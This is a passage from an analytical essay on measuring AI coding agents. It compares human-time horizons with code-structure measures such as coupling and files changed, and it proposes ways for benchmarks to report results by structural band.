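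An agent's estimate of its own chances of success is a poor substitute for an estimate of the code's structure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let agents read the code for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and asked how likely they were to succeed. The AUC of these estimates was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these is clearly better than chance. Gemini's average estimate was 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks. Newer models may estimate their chances better, but *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also found that failures of single attempts on SWE-bench Verified are hard to predict.

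#### What errors in the estimate would cost

Mistakes in predicting structure make its effect on the time horizon look smaller than it is. Suppose half of all requests are coupled, and a method classifies 80% of each kind correctly. Of the requests it labels local, 20% are really coupled, so the invented agent's horizon on them is 196 minutes instead of 240. Of those it labels coupled, 20% are local, so the horizon is 104 minutes instead of 85. The two horizons then differ by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.8. The labels would still be useful, but a forecaster who applied the full penalty measured from gold patches would be too pessimistic about requests labelled coupled and too optimistic about requests labelled local.

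### Why human time should stay

Human time can measure tasks that involve no code. METR was able to find that time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software only because tasks in both domains have a length in hours. Coupling metrics such as fan-in don't apply to tasks like filling in a web form.

Hours are easy to understand, and multiplying them by a wage gives an approximate cost. A count of coupled modules would be harder to convert into money. Time horizons are still an imperfect guide to economic value, though. METR notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI automates, and that some tasks are worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Converting a horizon into a productivity gain also requires data on how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its work.

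Structural measures also change with choices that have little to do with difficulty. A team that splits its code into many small files will have wider patches than one that keeps the same code in a few large files. The programming language matters too. Shayanfar and colleagues measured only Python tasks, and the same design could produce different numbers in a language with different rules for files and imports, so each language would need its own threshold for "coupled".

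Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for judging whether a property of tasks can serve as a scale for AI ability. Two of its criteria are that the property has the same objective meaning across tasks and that it predicts difficulty. Human time meets both fairly well for METR's suite as a whole. A structural measure might predict success on code changes, but its meaning varies between projects. Nguyen and Fithian also ask whether one difficulty number per task and one ability number per AI describe the results well. They would not if the coupling penalty differed between AIs, because one task could then be harder than another for one AI but easier for a different AI. No single scale, including hours, could rank those tasks correctly for both AIs.

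Human time may still be a poor scale for other fields. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a different scale may be best for robotics. For software, the case for using structure alongside hours is stronger than the case for replacing hours with it.

### Metrics that use both

Some benchmarks and researchers already separate results by structure. *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for improving the quality of existing code, reports each agent's results separately for single-file and multi-file tasks. Agents improved coding style and error handling less on multi-file tasks, but sometimes improved documentation more. Some configurations produced no usable output for multi-file tasks. A time-horizon estimate would have to count these cases as failures, because excluding them would make multi-file tasks look easier than they are. Al-Haque and Johnson propose reporting success by quartile of predicted difficulty.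 Shayanfar and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for meaningful groups of tasks, with the number attempted and resolved in each.

None of these proposals involves time horizons, but the extension is straightforward. A benchmark could report one horizon for local changes and another for coupled ones, or it could group tasks into bands by the number of files changed, such as one, two to five, and six or more, and report a horizon for each. Readers could then calculate the horizon for their own mix of work. Fitting all bands with the same slope would add only one parameter per band.

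The main obstacle is the small number of tasks. Repeated runs on one task usually have the same result, so each task counts as roughly one observation. With 100 local and 100 coupled tasks whose lengths are near an agent's horizon, the margin of error on the penalty would be about ±0.55. If the local horizon were really 2.8 times the coupled one, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.4 times. METR's suite has far fewer than 200 tasks near any current agent's horizon.

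A suite with a balanced structure would make better use of its tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest auditing benchmarks for tasks concentrated in a narrow structural range, such as small patches in shallow repositories. To measure a time horizon, designers would also need to balance structure within each range of task lengths, so that two-hour and eight-hour tasks include similar shares of coupled changes. This would prevent the false slowdown described above.

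Reweighting could help when a suite has an uneven mix of coupled and local tasks. METR's fit already gives less weight to each task in a large family, and it could also weight tasks so that coupled changes always make up, say, 30% of the total. Keeping that share fixed when the suite changes would make old and new horizons easier to compare. But if a suite lacks some kind of task, such as local tasks longer than eight hours, reweighting can't show how agents do on it.

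The easiest step would be to publish more data. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors publish structural indicators for each task and explain how their task selection rules limit those indicators. METR already publishes each task's human time and the result of every run, but keeps the text of about 85% of its tasks private. It could add the number of files in a reference solution, the number of modules that import them and the size of the codebase without revealing what the task is. It could also mark tasks that have no existing code. Anyone could then estimate the coupling penalty for every AI in the data.

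Before each task, benchmark designers could also ask the agent to list the files it expects to change, then publish that list next to the gold patch. Researchers could then fit the penalty twice, once with the real structure and once with the predicted one. Comparing the two fits would show how much of the benefit remains for a forecaster who has only the request and the code.
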